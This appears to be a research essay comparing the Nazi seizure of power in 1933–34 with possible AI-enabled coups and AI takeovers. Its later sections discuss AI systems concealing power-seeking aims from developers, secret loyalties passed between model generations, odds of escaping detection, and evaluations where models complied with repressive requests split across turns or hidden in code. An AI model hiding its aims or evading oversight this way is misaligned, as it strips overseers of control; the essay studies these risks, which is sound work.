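At every step between January 1933 and August 1934, Hitler needed people outside his party to sign, vote, obey or stand aside. A veto holder is a person or body whose refusal could have blocked a step. The table gives a rough date for each veto holder's last good chance to refuse, though some chances were much better than others.

| Veto holder | What it could have done | Last good chance |
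|---|---|---|
| Hindenburg | Refuse to appoint Hitler, or dismiss him | 30 January 1933, or June 1934 with the army's help |
| The army | Oppose the appointment, or defend a state government | 9 March 1933, or June 1934 on Hindenburg's order |
| Conservative ministers | Stay out of the cabinet, or reject the fire decree | 28 February 1933 |
| State governments | Use their police together against the SA | July 1932 for Prussia, early March 1933 for the rest |
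| Social Democrats and unions | Call a general strike | February 1933 |
| Courts | Restore the Prussian government | October 1932 |
| Churches | Condemn the arrests and the Enabling Act | March 1933 |

### Hindenburg, the generals and the ministers

Historians agree most that the takeover could have been stopped in January 1933. Beck and Jones cite Heinrich August Winkler, who holds that the men around Hindenburg chose Hitler when they had other options, especially after the Nazis' election losses in November and Strasser's break with the party. Bracher and Turner also blame this small circle. Hindenburg had turned Hitler down in August and November 1932 and could have done so again.

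He would still have needed someone else to govern. On 6 January, Otto Braun, the Social Democrat whom Papen had removed as prime minister of Prussia, proposed that Schleicher give him his government back. The two men would then dissolve the national and Prussian parliaments, postpone new elections until the spring, and fight the Nazis together in the meantime. Braun was willing to break with both his party and the constitution, according to Harsch's *German Social Democracy and the Rise of Nazism* (1993). Schleicher refused because he hoped to make Strasser prime minister of Prussia and did not want the state to regain its autonomy.

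On 26 January Schleicher asked two union leaders whether they would accept a dissolution of the Reichstag with no election until October, and they said no. Harsch thinks the Social Democrats could not have saved Schleicher by then. Braun's plan was more promising, but it too depended on Hindenburg, who alone could dissolve the Reichstag. Several powerful generals were telling Hindenburg that they looked favourably on Hitler.

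After appointing Hitler chancellor, Hindenburg could still have refused to sign the Reichstag Fire Decree, revoked it later or dismissed Hitler. Each of these would have meant admitting a mistake and finding another chancellor, and Hindenburg had wanted a government of the nationalist right. By 1934 he would also have needed the army to face millions of SA men, and the generals had little reason to do so once Hitler had taken their side against Röhm. If they had acted in June 1934, the most likely result would have been a military government, since no other parties remained to form a civilian one.

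The conservative ministers outnumbered the Nazis in the cabinet by nine to three. They could have voted down the fire decree on the morning of 28 February, or resigned together before the Enabling Act passed. Even afterwards, a joint resignation would have raised the question of whether the Act was still in force, because it was to expire if another cabinet replaced the one in office. Hugenberg resigned alone in June 1933, when his party was already dissolving, and the government carried on without him.

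Beck and Jones ask whether the conservatives ever had a coordinated strategy for containing Hitler or only a series of haphazard measures. The conservatives' record in the cabinet suggests the latter. They also wanted much of what Hitler was doing in these months, and a minister who had hoped for years to see the Communists and Social Democrats crushed had no obvious reason to resign while it was happening.

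### The states, the courts and the churches

The state governments commanded most of Germany's police, but the largest force, Prussia's, had been under national control since Papen took over the state. The other states then faced the Nazis one at a time. Bavaria's representatives in Berlin tried to negotiate a peaceful transfer of power that would protect the Bavarian People's Party from violence. The historian Winfried Becker, whose work Beck and Jones summarise, finds that the Nazis put them off. The Bavarian police might have dispersed the SA in Munich on 9 March, but they probably could not have held out against the national government once the army had refused to help.

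The courts had their best opportunity to stop the takeover in the Prussian case of 1932. After the ruling gave him a partial victory, Braun asked for control of the police and the justice ministry, and Papen refused. Even if the judges had restored the whole Prussian government, they could not have enforced their ruling against a president who sided with Papen.

The churches had no formal veto, but they could reach millions of people whom the left could not. The Catholic bishops had warned Catholics against Nazism before 1933. On 28 March, five days after the Centre Party voted for the Enabling Act, they withdrew their general prohibitions. Beck and Jones note that most Catholics did not share the Protestants' enthusiasm for the new state, so a firm stand by the bishops would have found Catholics willing to listen. It would also have endangered the Catholic schools and associations the bishops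 were trying to protect.

Protestant opposition began over control of the church. In late May 1933 opponents of the pro-Nazi German Christians narrowly got Friedrich von Bodelschwingh, who ran a large charitable institution in Bielefeld, elected as the first national bishop. He resigned within a month. Bodelschwingh had welcomed the Nazis' rise to power as a chance to unite the nation, and he avoided confronting the state over its treatment of Jews. The Confessing Church, the organised Protestant opposition, took shape that autumn, after the Nazis had outlawed every other party. Few historians would count the churches among the real chances to stop Hitler in 1933, because so many church leaders did not want to stop him.

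### The general strike debate

In March 1920 a general strike helped defeat the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing revolt that briefly drove the government out of Berlin. Many on the left later asked why nothing similar happened in 1933. Petroff and Petroff (1934) wondered how a movement with five million trade unionists and a million organised Social Democrats could collapse without resistance.

Unemployment is a large part of the reason no general strike followed when Papen removed the Prussian government in July 1932. At the time, 44.4% of union members had no job and another 22.3% were on short time, which left only a third in full-time work. People without jobs cannot strike, and employers could have hired them to replace those who did. The Communists called for a strike the day Papen acted, but almost nobody responded. The Social Democratic unions had made no practical preparations for one,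 although three days earlier the party's newspaper, *Vorwärts*, had threatened anyone who suspended the constitution with the fate of the Kapp Putsch, which a general strike had defeated in 1920.

It is hard to tell how many workers would have followed a call from the unions. Wilhelm Hoegner, a Social Democratic member of the Reichstag, was sure that they would all have obeyed it. Members later told union investigators that tens of thousands in their district had waited for orders to march. But union secretaries who went round Berlin on the day reported that most people had no will to fight. Communists working in the city's largest factories and offices found both excitement and indifference, and many workers who expected a strike said they would act only if their leaders told them to. The leaders were waiting for a spontaneous outburst like that of 1920. Harsch observes that when it did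 not come, they concluded that there was no will to resist.

The same argument resumed on 30 January 1933. Siegfried Aufhäuser, who led the white-collar unions, wanted to prepare a defensive struggle. Another union leader asked what the aim of a strike would be if Hitler came to power constitutionally. Braun thought unemployment ruled out a strike. On 5 February Otto Wels, the Social Democrats' chairman, told the union leaders that workers kept asking when they should walk out. The unions had made preparations by then, but their leaders opposed even a one-day protest.

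Rudolf Breitscheid, a leader of the Social Democrats in the Reichstag, argued in a speech on 31 January that the party should wait. He expected the Nazis and conservatives to fall out, and he thought an uprising would unite them. He believed the party should prepare but not act as long as Hitler stayed within the constitution, because acting would lead to the loss of its newspapers, meetings and all its rights. Breitscheid was right that the cabinet was divided, but the party lost its newspapers and meetings within weeks anyway.

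The split between the workers' parties made a strike harder still. Breitscheid feared that the Communists would turn even a limited strike into a battle with the army. The Communists had spent years denouncing the Social Democrats as a wing of fascism. Late in February Communist leaders finally proposed a meeting with Friedrich Stampfer, the editor of *Vorwärts*. They arranged it for 28 February, but it did not take place because the Reichstag burned the night before and the police arrested Communist leaders.

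According to Harsch, liberal historians in the 1950s condemned the failure to resist in July 1932, while later German scholars have mostly thought that resistance would have failed. She agrees with the later scholars, but still blames the leaders for not preparing. Blick, writing from further left in *Fascism in Germany* (1975), argues that workers did not resist in 1933 because their leaders told them not to. This explains the discipline of organised workers better than it explains how unarmed strikers could have beaten the army and the police.

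A credible threat of a strike might have achieved more than a strike. Karl Rohe and Hans Mommsen have suggested that visible preparations could have made Papen and Schleicher think twice about removing the Prussian government. Hitler's behaviour supports them. In January he decided against banning the Communists because of the risk of a general strike, but by mid-April Goebbels expected little trouble from seizing the unions. The unions still had their members' loyalty. In workplace elections at about 300 firms that March, they won 81.5% of the blue-collar vote on average, against 4.9% for the Nazi organisation. But the Nazis had become more confident because they had watched the unions let the fire decree, the mass arrests and the Enabling Act pass without a strike.

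### The logic of isolation

Many of the veto holders counted on one another. In early February, Social Democratic leaders hoped that Hindenburg, the army and the southern states, especially Bavaria, would prevent a dictatorship. Bavaria's government was itself relying on Hindenburg and the army.

Each group also had some reason to think it would be spared. The unions distanced themselves from the Social Democrats, who kept their distance from the Communists. At the end of March, Wels asked the Socialist International, the federation of socialist parties, to withdraw "exaggerated" reports of Nazi violence because he hoped to get the party's newspapers back. On 17 May the party's remaining members of the Reichstag voted for a declaration supporting Hitler's foreign policy, after Frick had hinted that their lives depended on it. Hitler joined in the applause, but Frick banned the party five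 weeks later.

An example with invented numbers shows why waiting was dangerous. A government of strength 45 faces five groups, each of strength 20, and the stronger side always wins. The government attacks one group at a time and adds half of each defeated group's strength to its own.

| Groups defeated | Government | Remaining groups combined | If all of them resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 100 | The groups win |
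| 1 | 55 | 80 | The groups win |
| 2 | 65 | 60 | The government wins |
| 3 | 75 | 40 | The government wins |

At the start, any three groups acting together would win 60 to 45, but two would lose 40 to 45. A group therefore has to be confident of two allies before it resists. A group that waits has a four in five chance of surviving the first round if the government picks its target at random. After one defeat, three of the four remaining groups must act together to win. After two defeats, three of the original five groups remain, but they are too weak to win even together.

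The government overtakes the groups sooner because it absorbs strength from those it defeats. If it absorbed nothing, the groups would still lead by 60 to 45 after two defeats and fall behind only after the third. The Nazis did gain from their victims. Göring took control of the Prussian police, the Labour Front took over the unions' members, and the SA absorbed the Stahlhelm.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, study the same problem from the viewpoint of those who permit a change. In one of their examples, the elite in an absolute monarchy would prefer a constitutional monarchy. But a constitutional monarchy would let the middle class decide what came next, and they would choose full democracy, which the elite likes least. An elite that looks far enough ahead therefore refuses the reform. Papen and Hugenberg faced a similar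 choice in January 1933. They preferred a cabinet under Hitler to the Republic, and they accepted it because they expected to control the next decision themselves.

Uncertainty about a leader's aims can have a similar effect on voters. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) models a government that passes a reform which might later help it evade the rule of law. Citizens must decide whether to replace the government without knowing what it intends. In the model, even citizens who firmly oppose authoritarian rule may keep supporting the government and so enable such rule. A survey experiment in Poland supported this. The model fits some of the Germans who trusted Hitler's promises in March 1933, but he had never hidden his wish to end democracy. For many groups, the more important uncertainty was whom he would attack next and whether anyone else would resist, which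 is also how Ermakoff explains the Centre Party's vote.

The toy example simplifies by treating strength as one quantity, though a bloc of votes cannot stop a police squad. It also assumes the groups are equally strong, when the army alone could probably have crushed the SA in early 1933. It ignores the losses from fighting, the takeover's legal form, which made obedience easier, and the chance that an attack on one group would alarm the others into acting.

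The model's most misleading assumption is that all five groups oppose the government. The army and the conservatives wanted the left destroyed and helped Hitler do it. If these two groups start on the government's side, the government leads by 85 to 60 before it has attacked anyone. That is closer to the position in February 1933, and suggests that the best chance to stop Hitler came before the conservatives joined him.

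### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea's parliament defeated President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law within hours. Yoon had sent troops to the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) describes how lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to end martial law, which forced the cabinet to lift it. On 14 December the Assembly impeached Yoon by 204 votes to 85. According to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*, 12 members of his own party voted with the majority. In Germany, no member of Hugenberg's party voted against the Enabling Act.

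The Constitutional Court's eight judges then unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025, as Gong (2025) reported in *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*. In February 2026 another court sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection, and he has appealed. In a separate case, covered in Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), prosecutors said he had sent drones over Pyongyang to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law.

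Unlike the Reichstag, the Assembly was in existence, had a majority opposed to the president, and could not be dissolved by him. Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag, as he did in July 1930, and no Reichstag existed to object when he signed the fire decree.

Yoon also made the threat obvious. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that democratic institutions are designed to resist obvious dangers such as violent takeovers, and that their defenders often disagree about whether a seemingly legal measure is a threat. Such disagreement is unlikely when soldiers surround a parliament. The South Korean case is therefore good evidence that a quick, joint refusal can defeat a sudden seizure of power, but weaker evidence about a slow one. Nobody knows how the Assembly would have responded to a narrower decree aimed at first only at people accused of helping North Korea.

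## How closely could an AI takeover follow this pattern?

Writers on AI risk describe three ways most people could lose control of their society. In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group uses AI systems to seize power. In an AI takeover, AI systems seek power for themselves, perhaps through human allies. In a gradual drift, people lose influence as AI systems take over their work, without anyone intending it. Of the three, Hitler's rise is most like an AI-enabled coup and least like a gradual drift.

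### Three routes

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, concerns future AI systems that surpass top human experts at weapons design, political strategy, hacking and other skills useful for seizing power. The report identifies three risk factors. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI company could build in secret loyalties that auditors cannot detect. And a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. These factors reinforce one another. For example, a company head whose AI workforce obeyed only him could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next, until the armed forces were using systems loyal to him.

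One of the report's scenarios is an executive coup. A head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and gains sole access to a huge AI workforce skilled in strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslide victories. He uses the AI systems to watch the population and selectively prosecute opponents. The systems also carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. Eventually he replaces the legislature with a body of his own, and nobody can effectively resist.

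Hitler did much the same with older tools, using emergency powers, police and votes to remove the checks on his office as head of government. The scenario gives its leader two advantages that Hitler succeeded without. Hitler never won a landslide in a free election, so he had to bargain with Hugenberg and the Centre Party, and most historians think he exploited the Reichstag fire without having arranged it.

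An AI system seeking power for itself would probably need help from people who already held office. Forethought points out that a coup leader might rely on AI systems that only pretend to share his aims. Those systems could take power from him after his coup succeeded. The leader would then resemble Papen, who thought he could control Hitler.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power to AI over time. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on human labour and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, firms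 that kept people in charge would lose to firms that did not. Workers would then have less money to spend and less to gain from striking, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

This outcome could occur without anyone wanting it, whereas Hitler had wanted to end democracy for years. The drift looks more like the years before he took office, when government by decree became routine. Even that decline was partly deliberate, since Papen and Schleicher were by then working openly against the Republic. But it suggests that a drift could make a later coup easier by accustoming people to institutions that no longer do much.

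### Comparing the features

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) divides the most dangerous cases into three parts. An actor acquires power with the help of AI, uses it to disempower most people, and entrenches the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. In Germany, acquisition and disempowerment happened together. Hitler himself had few powers on 30 January 1933, and he gained more by taking them from others. For example, the arrest of the Communist deputies gave the Nazis a majority of their own.

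The table compares five features of the German case with the three routes.

| Feature of 1933–34 | Leader using AI | AI systems seeking power | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful entry | Close match | Partial match, through contracts instead of appointments | Partial match, through ordinary business decisions |
| Use of a crisis | Close match | Possible | Unnecessary |
| Delegated powers that do not lapse | Close match | Close match | Close match |
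| Replaced staff | Could go much further | Could go much further | Could go much further |
| Removal of rival force | Close match | Uncertain, since the rivals may include other AI systems | No equivalent |

Lawful entry would be easy for a sitting president or prime minister. An AI system would enter an institution when an official bought it or a manager gave it a task. This usual commercial route has no equivalent of 30 January 1933, when Hindenburg could have kept Hitler out by refusing to appoint him. Thousands of buyers would each make a small decision, and few would see it as a decision about who governs. Stead and Hobbs also list sudden ways of acquiring AI power, such as hacking a system or seizing control of it by force.

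The supply of AI is concentrated, however. According to Stead and Hobbs, three companies control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes around 90% of the most advanced chips. Prussia's police were a similar concentration of power in Germany, and Papen's takeover of the state government in 1932 put them within reach of whoever came to power next. A government that took over one or two large AI companies could gain a comparable advantage, but while those companies stayed independent, they could also block much of what it attempted by refusing to cooperate.

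Crises would help a leader even if he did nothing to cause them. Forethought expects that war, pandemics or political instability could lead heads of state to deploy AI systems quickly, with little oversight. AI could add to the turmoil through job losses, international rivalry and polarising disputes. Frick needed a night to prepare a decree after the Reichstag fire, but a leader with capable AI advisers could have drafts ready for many emergencies.

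The comparison is closest for delegated powers. Nobody with the authority to revoke the Reichstag Fire Decree ever did so. A law could give an AI system's authority an expiry date, but this would help little if no one else could do the work by then. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people who expect AI to take over an occupation could stop training for it, and firms could stop paying for the training, so that human skills decline even before the machines are ready. Hindenburg could have restored the suspended rights with a signature, but a government that wanted to take back its tax office from AI systems might need years to train the staff.

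The German precedent is least useful as a guide to staffing, because Hitler kept nearly all the existing officials and so had to give them reasons to obey. Forethought argues that AI could replace such people altogether. Officials can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist, as a few did in Germany. By replacing them with AI, a leader could remove that obstacle even from bodies meant to check him, such as an electoral commission.

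AI would also let a government use powers it already has. Forethought notes that governments often leave laws unenforced because they lack staff. Göring solved this problem with auxiliary policemen, who were openly violent. AI systems could search records and monitor messages without visible violence, so bystanders would find the enforcement harder to notice.

Hitler dealt with rival armed forces by having the SA's leaders killed, which secured the army's support but left him dependent on it. Forethought observes that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A leader who controlled even part of an automated army might therefore not need to bargain with generals. If AI systems sought power for themselves, their most capable opponents might be AI systems with different aims. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about power-seeking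 AI, is more hopeful about preventing one system from gaining an overwhelming advantage than about preventing several from joining forces.

Entrenchment could go far beyond Hitler's. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have always needed a coalition of generals, security chiefs and officials who could turn against them, and that populations have had some influence because their rulers needed workers and soldiers. Rival states and the deaths of leaders have also brought change. Hitler depended on all these people until the end, and foreign armies destroyed his regime after twelve years. A ruler whose soldiers and workers were machines, and whose country had a lasting lead in AI, would face far fewer of these constraints. The ruler's values might even outlive the ruler if the AI systems kept following them.

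### What an AI would start without

On 30 January 1933 Hitler already had advantages that no AI system starts with. He could hold an office that obliged officials to deal with him, and he had a mass party and the SA behind him. When a mayor resigned in March, a party member was usually available to take the post, and SA men acted when the police held back.

Copying could make up for some of this. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as skilled as a top expert, provided the system used computation as efficiently as the human brain. The copies could work around the clock, and each might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. That would be more labour than the Nazi Party ever had. But SA men fed themselves and could walk into a town hall, whereas the copies would run on someone else's chips and could act only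 through the systems they were connected to. They would need access to accounts, machinery or people to make use of their numbers.

Copies of one AI system might be more united than the Nazis were, because they would share much more than party members do. Röhm and Hitler wanted different things from the same movement, and their quarrel could have led the army to intervene. Copies would also share weaknesses, so an investigator who found a hidden loyalty in one copy would have reason to suspect all of them.

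An AI's speed would not shorten every delay. Frick's overnight draft might have taken an AI a few minutes, but the ministers would still have met in the morning. Hitler waited five weeks for an election and more than a year for Hindenburg to die. Speed would help most with preparation and with steps that need nobody's consent, such as breaking into a computer network. A takeover through parliaments and courts would still have to move at their pace unless AI systems had replaced the people in them.

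These differences make a human leader more dangerous in the near term than an AI acting alone. The leader already holds office and needs only the labour, which an AI system could supply, while an AI acting alone would still have to gain office. Each therefore has something to offer the other, just as Hitler could offer the conservatives voters and they could offer him access to Hindenburg.

### How much foresight would it need?

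A full plan for the German takeover would have covered 549 days, but nobody seems to have looked more than about four months ahead. Waiting for reactions can greatly reduce the planning needed. If each of nine steps could meet with three different reactions, a plan that covered every possibility on the first day would have to deal with 19,683 (3⁹) sequences of reactions. Someone who waited to see each reaction before choosing the next step would face three possibilities at a time, or 27 in all.

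On this argument, an AI could carry out a staged takeover without being able to plan one from start to finish. It would have to recognise which opportunities increased its power, take them and remember what it had learned. It might not aim at a takeover at first. Carlsmith notes that an AI could start by seeking somewhat more freedom, more resources or a better chance of survival, though he expects it would have to aim at taking over at some point.

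The main reply is that an aim must last even if a plan does not. Carlsmith's three groups of conditions for rational power-seeking help separate the aim from the plan, and Hitler met all of the conditions.

| Condition | What an AI would need | Hitler's case |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | To make plans, carry them out consistently, and include taking over among the options it considers | He refused the vice-chancellorship and held out for the chancellorship |
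| Aims | To care about results in the world, over a long enough period for power to be useful | He had wanted to end democracy since the 1920s |
| Incentives | To expect more from the attempt than from the best peaceful alternative | He turned to elections after the putsch had failed |

Carlsmith's point about time concerns how far ahead an AI cares about results, which differs from how far ahead it plans. In his example, an AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that would take longer than that. An AI that cared only about the next month would have no reason to begin an eighteen-month takeover, even if each step took only a week to plan. It would have to care about what happened after day 549, when it would first have full power.

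AI systems may or may not care that far ahead. Carlsmith expects developers to want systems that pursue goals over long periods, such as making money over the next year, and such systems would care about outcomes at least that far ahead. The usual argument for expecting an AI takeover often assumes that an AI will care about the entire future, and he considers this one of the argument's weaker parts.

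The aim would also have to survive changes in the AI system itself. Hitler was the same man in 1934 as in 1930, but developers often replace their models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by the AI testing organisation METR, records measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026, with three other versions in between. Over 549 days, the length of the Nazi consolidation, an aim would have to last through several generations of models, either because training kept producing it or because each generation deliberately passed it to the next.

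An AI would have to conceal more than Hitler did. He had told the public that he meant to destroy the parliamentary system, and millions of people voted for him anyway. He kept secret only whom he would attack next. An AI that announced such an aim would lose its access, so it would have to hide the aim from its developers and users for as long as they could still stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that they had a 5% chance of discovering the aim each month. The AI would have a 77% chance of keeping it hidden for five months, but only a 40% chance for eighteen. It could improve these odds by taking over faster, but not by planning in short steps.

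A leader using AI could follow this pattern more easily. Heads of government have legitimate reasons to demand loyal and secret AI systems, and Forethought thinks they could press for such systems without yet intending to seize power. The leader could provide the lasting aim and use the AI for advice on the next step.

Short steps also affect whether an attempt is worthwhile. An AI that reasons by expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability, will try only if its chance of success is greater than (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*), where *S* is the value it places on success, *F* on failure and *B* on its best peaceful alternative. With a value of 100 for success, 60 for the alternative and 0 for failure, the chance must exceed 60%. A modest step towards more power might raise the AI's position to 70 if it worked and lower it to 55 if it did not, which would make the step worth trying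 at any chance above 33%.

The difference depends on how people respond to a failed step. Hitler went to prison after 1923 but was free within about a year, and when his negotiations failed in August 1932 he lost only votes. If developers responded to the first suspicious act by retraining or withdrawing a system, it could lose as much from a failed small step as from a failed open revolt. The small step would then need a higher chance of success than the revolt, because it offers less to gain. In the example, if failing at the small step were worth 0, its threshold would rise from 33% to 86%. Carlsmith adds that an AI may object to some of the actions required, such as lying or killing, and that these objections matter most when it has only a few routes to power.

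### AI time horizons and the 549 days

The best-known measure of how long a task AI systems can complete comes from METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR gives people and models the same tasks, uses the people's times to measure difficulty, and fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months, and that a November 2026 update found some capabilities still improving exponentially. METR's own report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

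METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then used. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extrapolates from benchmark scores to a higher figure of 26.7 hours, at an 80% success rate, for the most capable models on 1 September 2026.

It is tempting to compare this figure with Hitler's eighteen months. Someone working eight hours a day, five days a week, would put in about 3,100 hours over 549 days, or roughly 3,000 with some holidays. Going from 27 hours to 3,000 is an increase of 111 times, which takes 6.8 doublings. At four months each, they would take about 27 months, until around the end of 2028. The same calculation for shorter periods gives earlier dates:

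| Period in the German case | Working hours | Doublings from 27 hours | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weeks, from the demand for an election to the vote | 200 | 2.9 | 12 |
| Four months, the longest lookahead | 700 | 4.7 | 19 |
| 549 days, the whole takeover | 3,000 | 6.8 | 27 |

These dates don't predict when an AI could take over a country, because the horizons they are based on don't measure that ability. Even if they did, the disagreement over whether a takeover needs eighteen months of planning or only four would shift the date by only about eight months, because the horizons grow exponentially.

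METR warns that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can act on its own. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models did worse on messier work. People opposing a takeover could also discover the plan, form alliances or call a general strike, whereas repairing a program involves no such opposition.

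Judgement is also harder to measure and, so far, harder for AI. Newsroom America reports that METR's new tests included designing evaluations of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-written designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Predicting whether a general will keep his word seems closer to these tasks than to debugging, but nobody has measured how close.

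METR's usual standard of 50% success would be too low for a plot. An AI with an even chance at each of nine independent steps would complete all nine about once in 512 attempts. Adding up the lengths of the steps also wouldn't give the length of the whole task by METR's measure. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is a complex debugging job in which each repair reveals a new problem. Hitler's takeover falls somewhere between the two, because each step depended on the results of earlier ones, but different people prepared the steps and much of the time was spent waiting.

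Even within software, the figures are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so doublings don't always represent the same amount of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. That would shift the dates in the table by about five months either way.

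METR calculates human times from successful attempts, and in the same check, accounting for failures raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The figure of 549 days also comes from a successful attempt. No comparable group has attempted the same takeover under the same conditions, so its difficulty cannot be estimated from human times.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a larger correction. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or another 20 months at four months each, and Naam argues that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly. He had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. Together, these findings support rapid progress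 on well-defined technical work, but they don't establish when an AI could run a political campaign.

### Power gained by trade and within the law

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who worries less about takeover than many others in the field, questions the assumption that AI systems with different aims would turn to force. He argues that different values are not enough to cause violent takeovers, since people have long lived among others who do not share their values and most have never tried to overthrow those others. AI systems might instead become powerful by working, trading and accumulating wealth, as successful people do now. Barnett thinks this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself.

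Barnett supports the second claim by imagining robots that behave exactly like people and feel happiness and pain in the same way, but are made of silicon. If they lawfully came to own most of the world's wealth, he sees no more reason to object than if a group of humans did. He argues that anyone who fears a peaceful AI takeover should therefore point to a morally relevant difference between real AI systems and these robots. He accepts that there could be one, for instance if the AI systems felt nothing.

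One critic replies that people have duties to the future because they make these systems. If an oracle announced that the babies in a nursery would one day be extremely influential, their carers would have good reason to put unusual effort into raising them. Another critic cites the Neanderthals, who died out largely because of modern humans, apparently without a single decisive attack. Barnett agrees that this shows extinction is possible, but denies that it supports the view that a more capable population with different values is bound to destroy a weaker one.

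Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to worry even if every AI system obeys the law. In the milder form of their scenario, people stay rich while a growing share of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In the severe form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Barnett's robots would enjoy what they bought, but the economy Kulveit and colleagues describe might end up performing vast calculations of no value to anyone. Courts would have no grounds to intervene, because the AI systems would have broken no law.

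The German case is most relevant to the words "within the law". Lawful gains are reassuring only as long as whoever makes them cannot rewrite the law. Hitler became chancellor lawfully, and within eighteen months his cabinet had retroactively declared murders legal. Wealth does not automatically let AI systems rewrite the law, but Kulveit and colleagues expect economic power to influence legislation, which would then produce more economic power. Barnett's argument is strongest where many AI systems and people hold power and none of them can change the rules alone.

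Trade offers similarly limited protection. Hugenberg's party and the Centre Party each struck a bargain with Hitler, and both dissolved soon after he stopped needing them. People who trade with AI systems would be safer as long as they could offer something the systems could not get more cheaply elsewhere.

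## Would AI systems go along with a stepwise seizure of power?

Hitler needed policemen to make arrests, clerks to dismiss their colleagues and judges to uphold the bans. A leader who gave this work to AI systems would instead need those systems to comply. In 2026 several research groups tested how AI models respond to requests for help gaining or abusing power, mainly by counting how often the models refused.

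### Refusing a dictator

*The Dictatorship Eval*, by Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall, tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The scenarios involved requests for help with tasks such as mass surveillance, disinformation and using customer data to target a company's critics. They had six levels of difficulty. At the lowest, the request was direct. Higher levels used euphemisms, spread the request over several turns of conversation or put it in a document. At the sixth, the model got an ordinary programming task, but the surrounding code made its repressive purpose fairly obvious. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as resistance.

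Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When a request was spread over several turns, DeepSeek complied every time, but Claude and GPT behaved as before. At the sixth level, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning the database's purpose.

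This last level is the closest to how most officials took part in 1933. A clerk who processed a dismissal in April was applying a paragraph of the Civil Service Law to a personnel file, and nobody asked him to help found a dictatorship. Hall's test was also easier than a real case would be, because the code revealed the purpose. A careful leader could divide the work so that no single system had enough information to recognise that purpose.

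Later models seem to do better. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post by Live in the Future, reports results from Hall's online leaderboard on 20 July 2026, when it covered 20 models, 103 unpublished scenarios and nine levels. Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 each resisted 91.3% of the requests, GPT-5.6 Sol 85.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 11.7%. One new level spread the harm over a series of coding requests, none of which looked malicious alone. Claude Fable 5 resisted 22 of 24 of these, and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 resisted 1 of 21.

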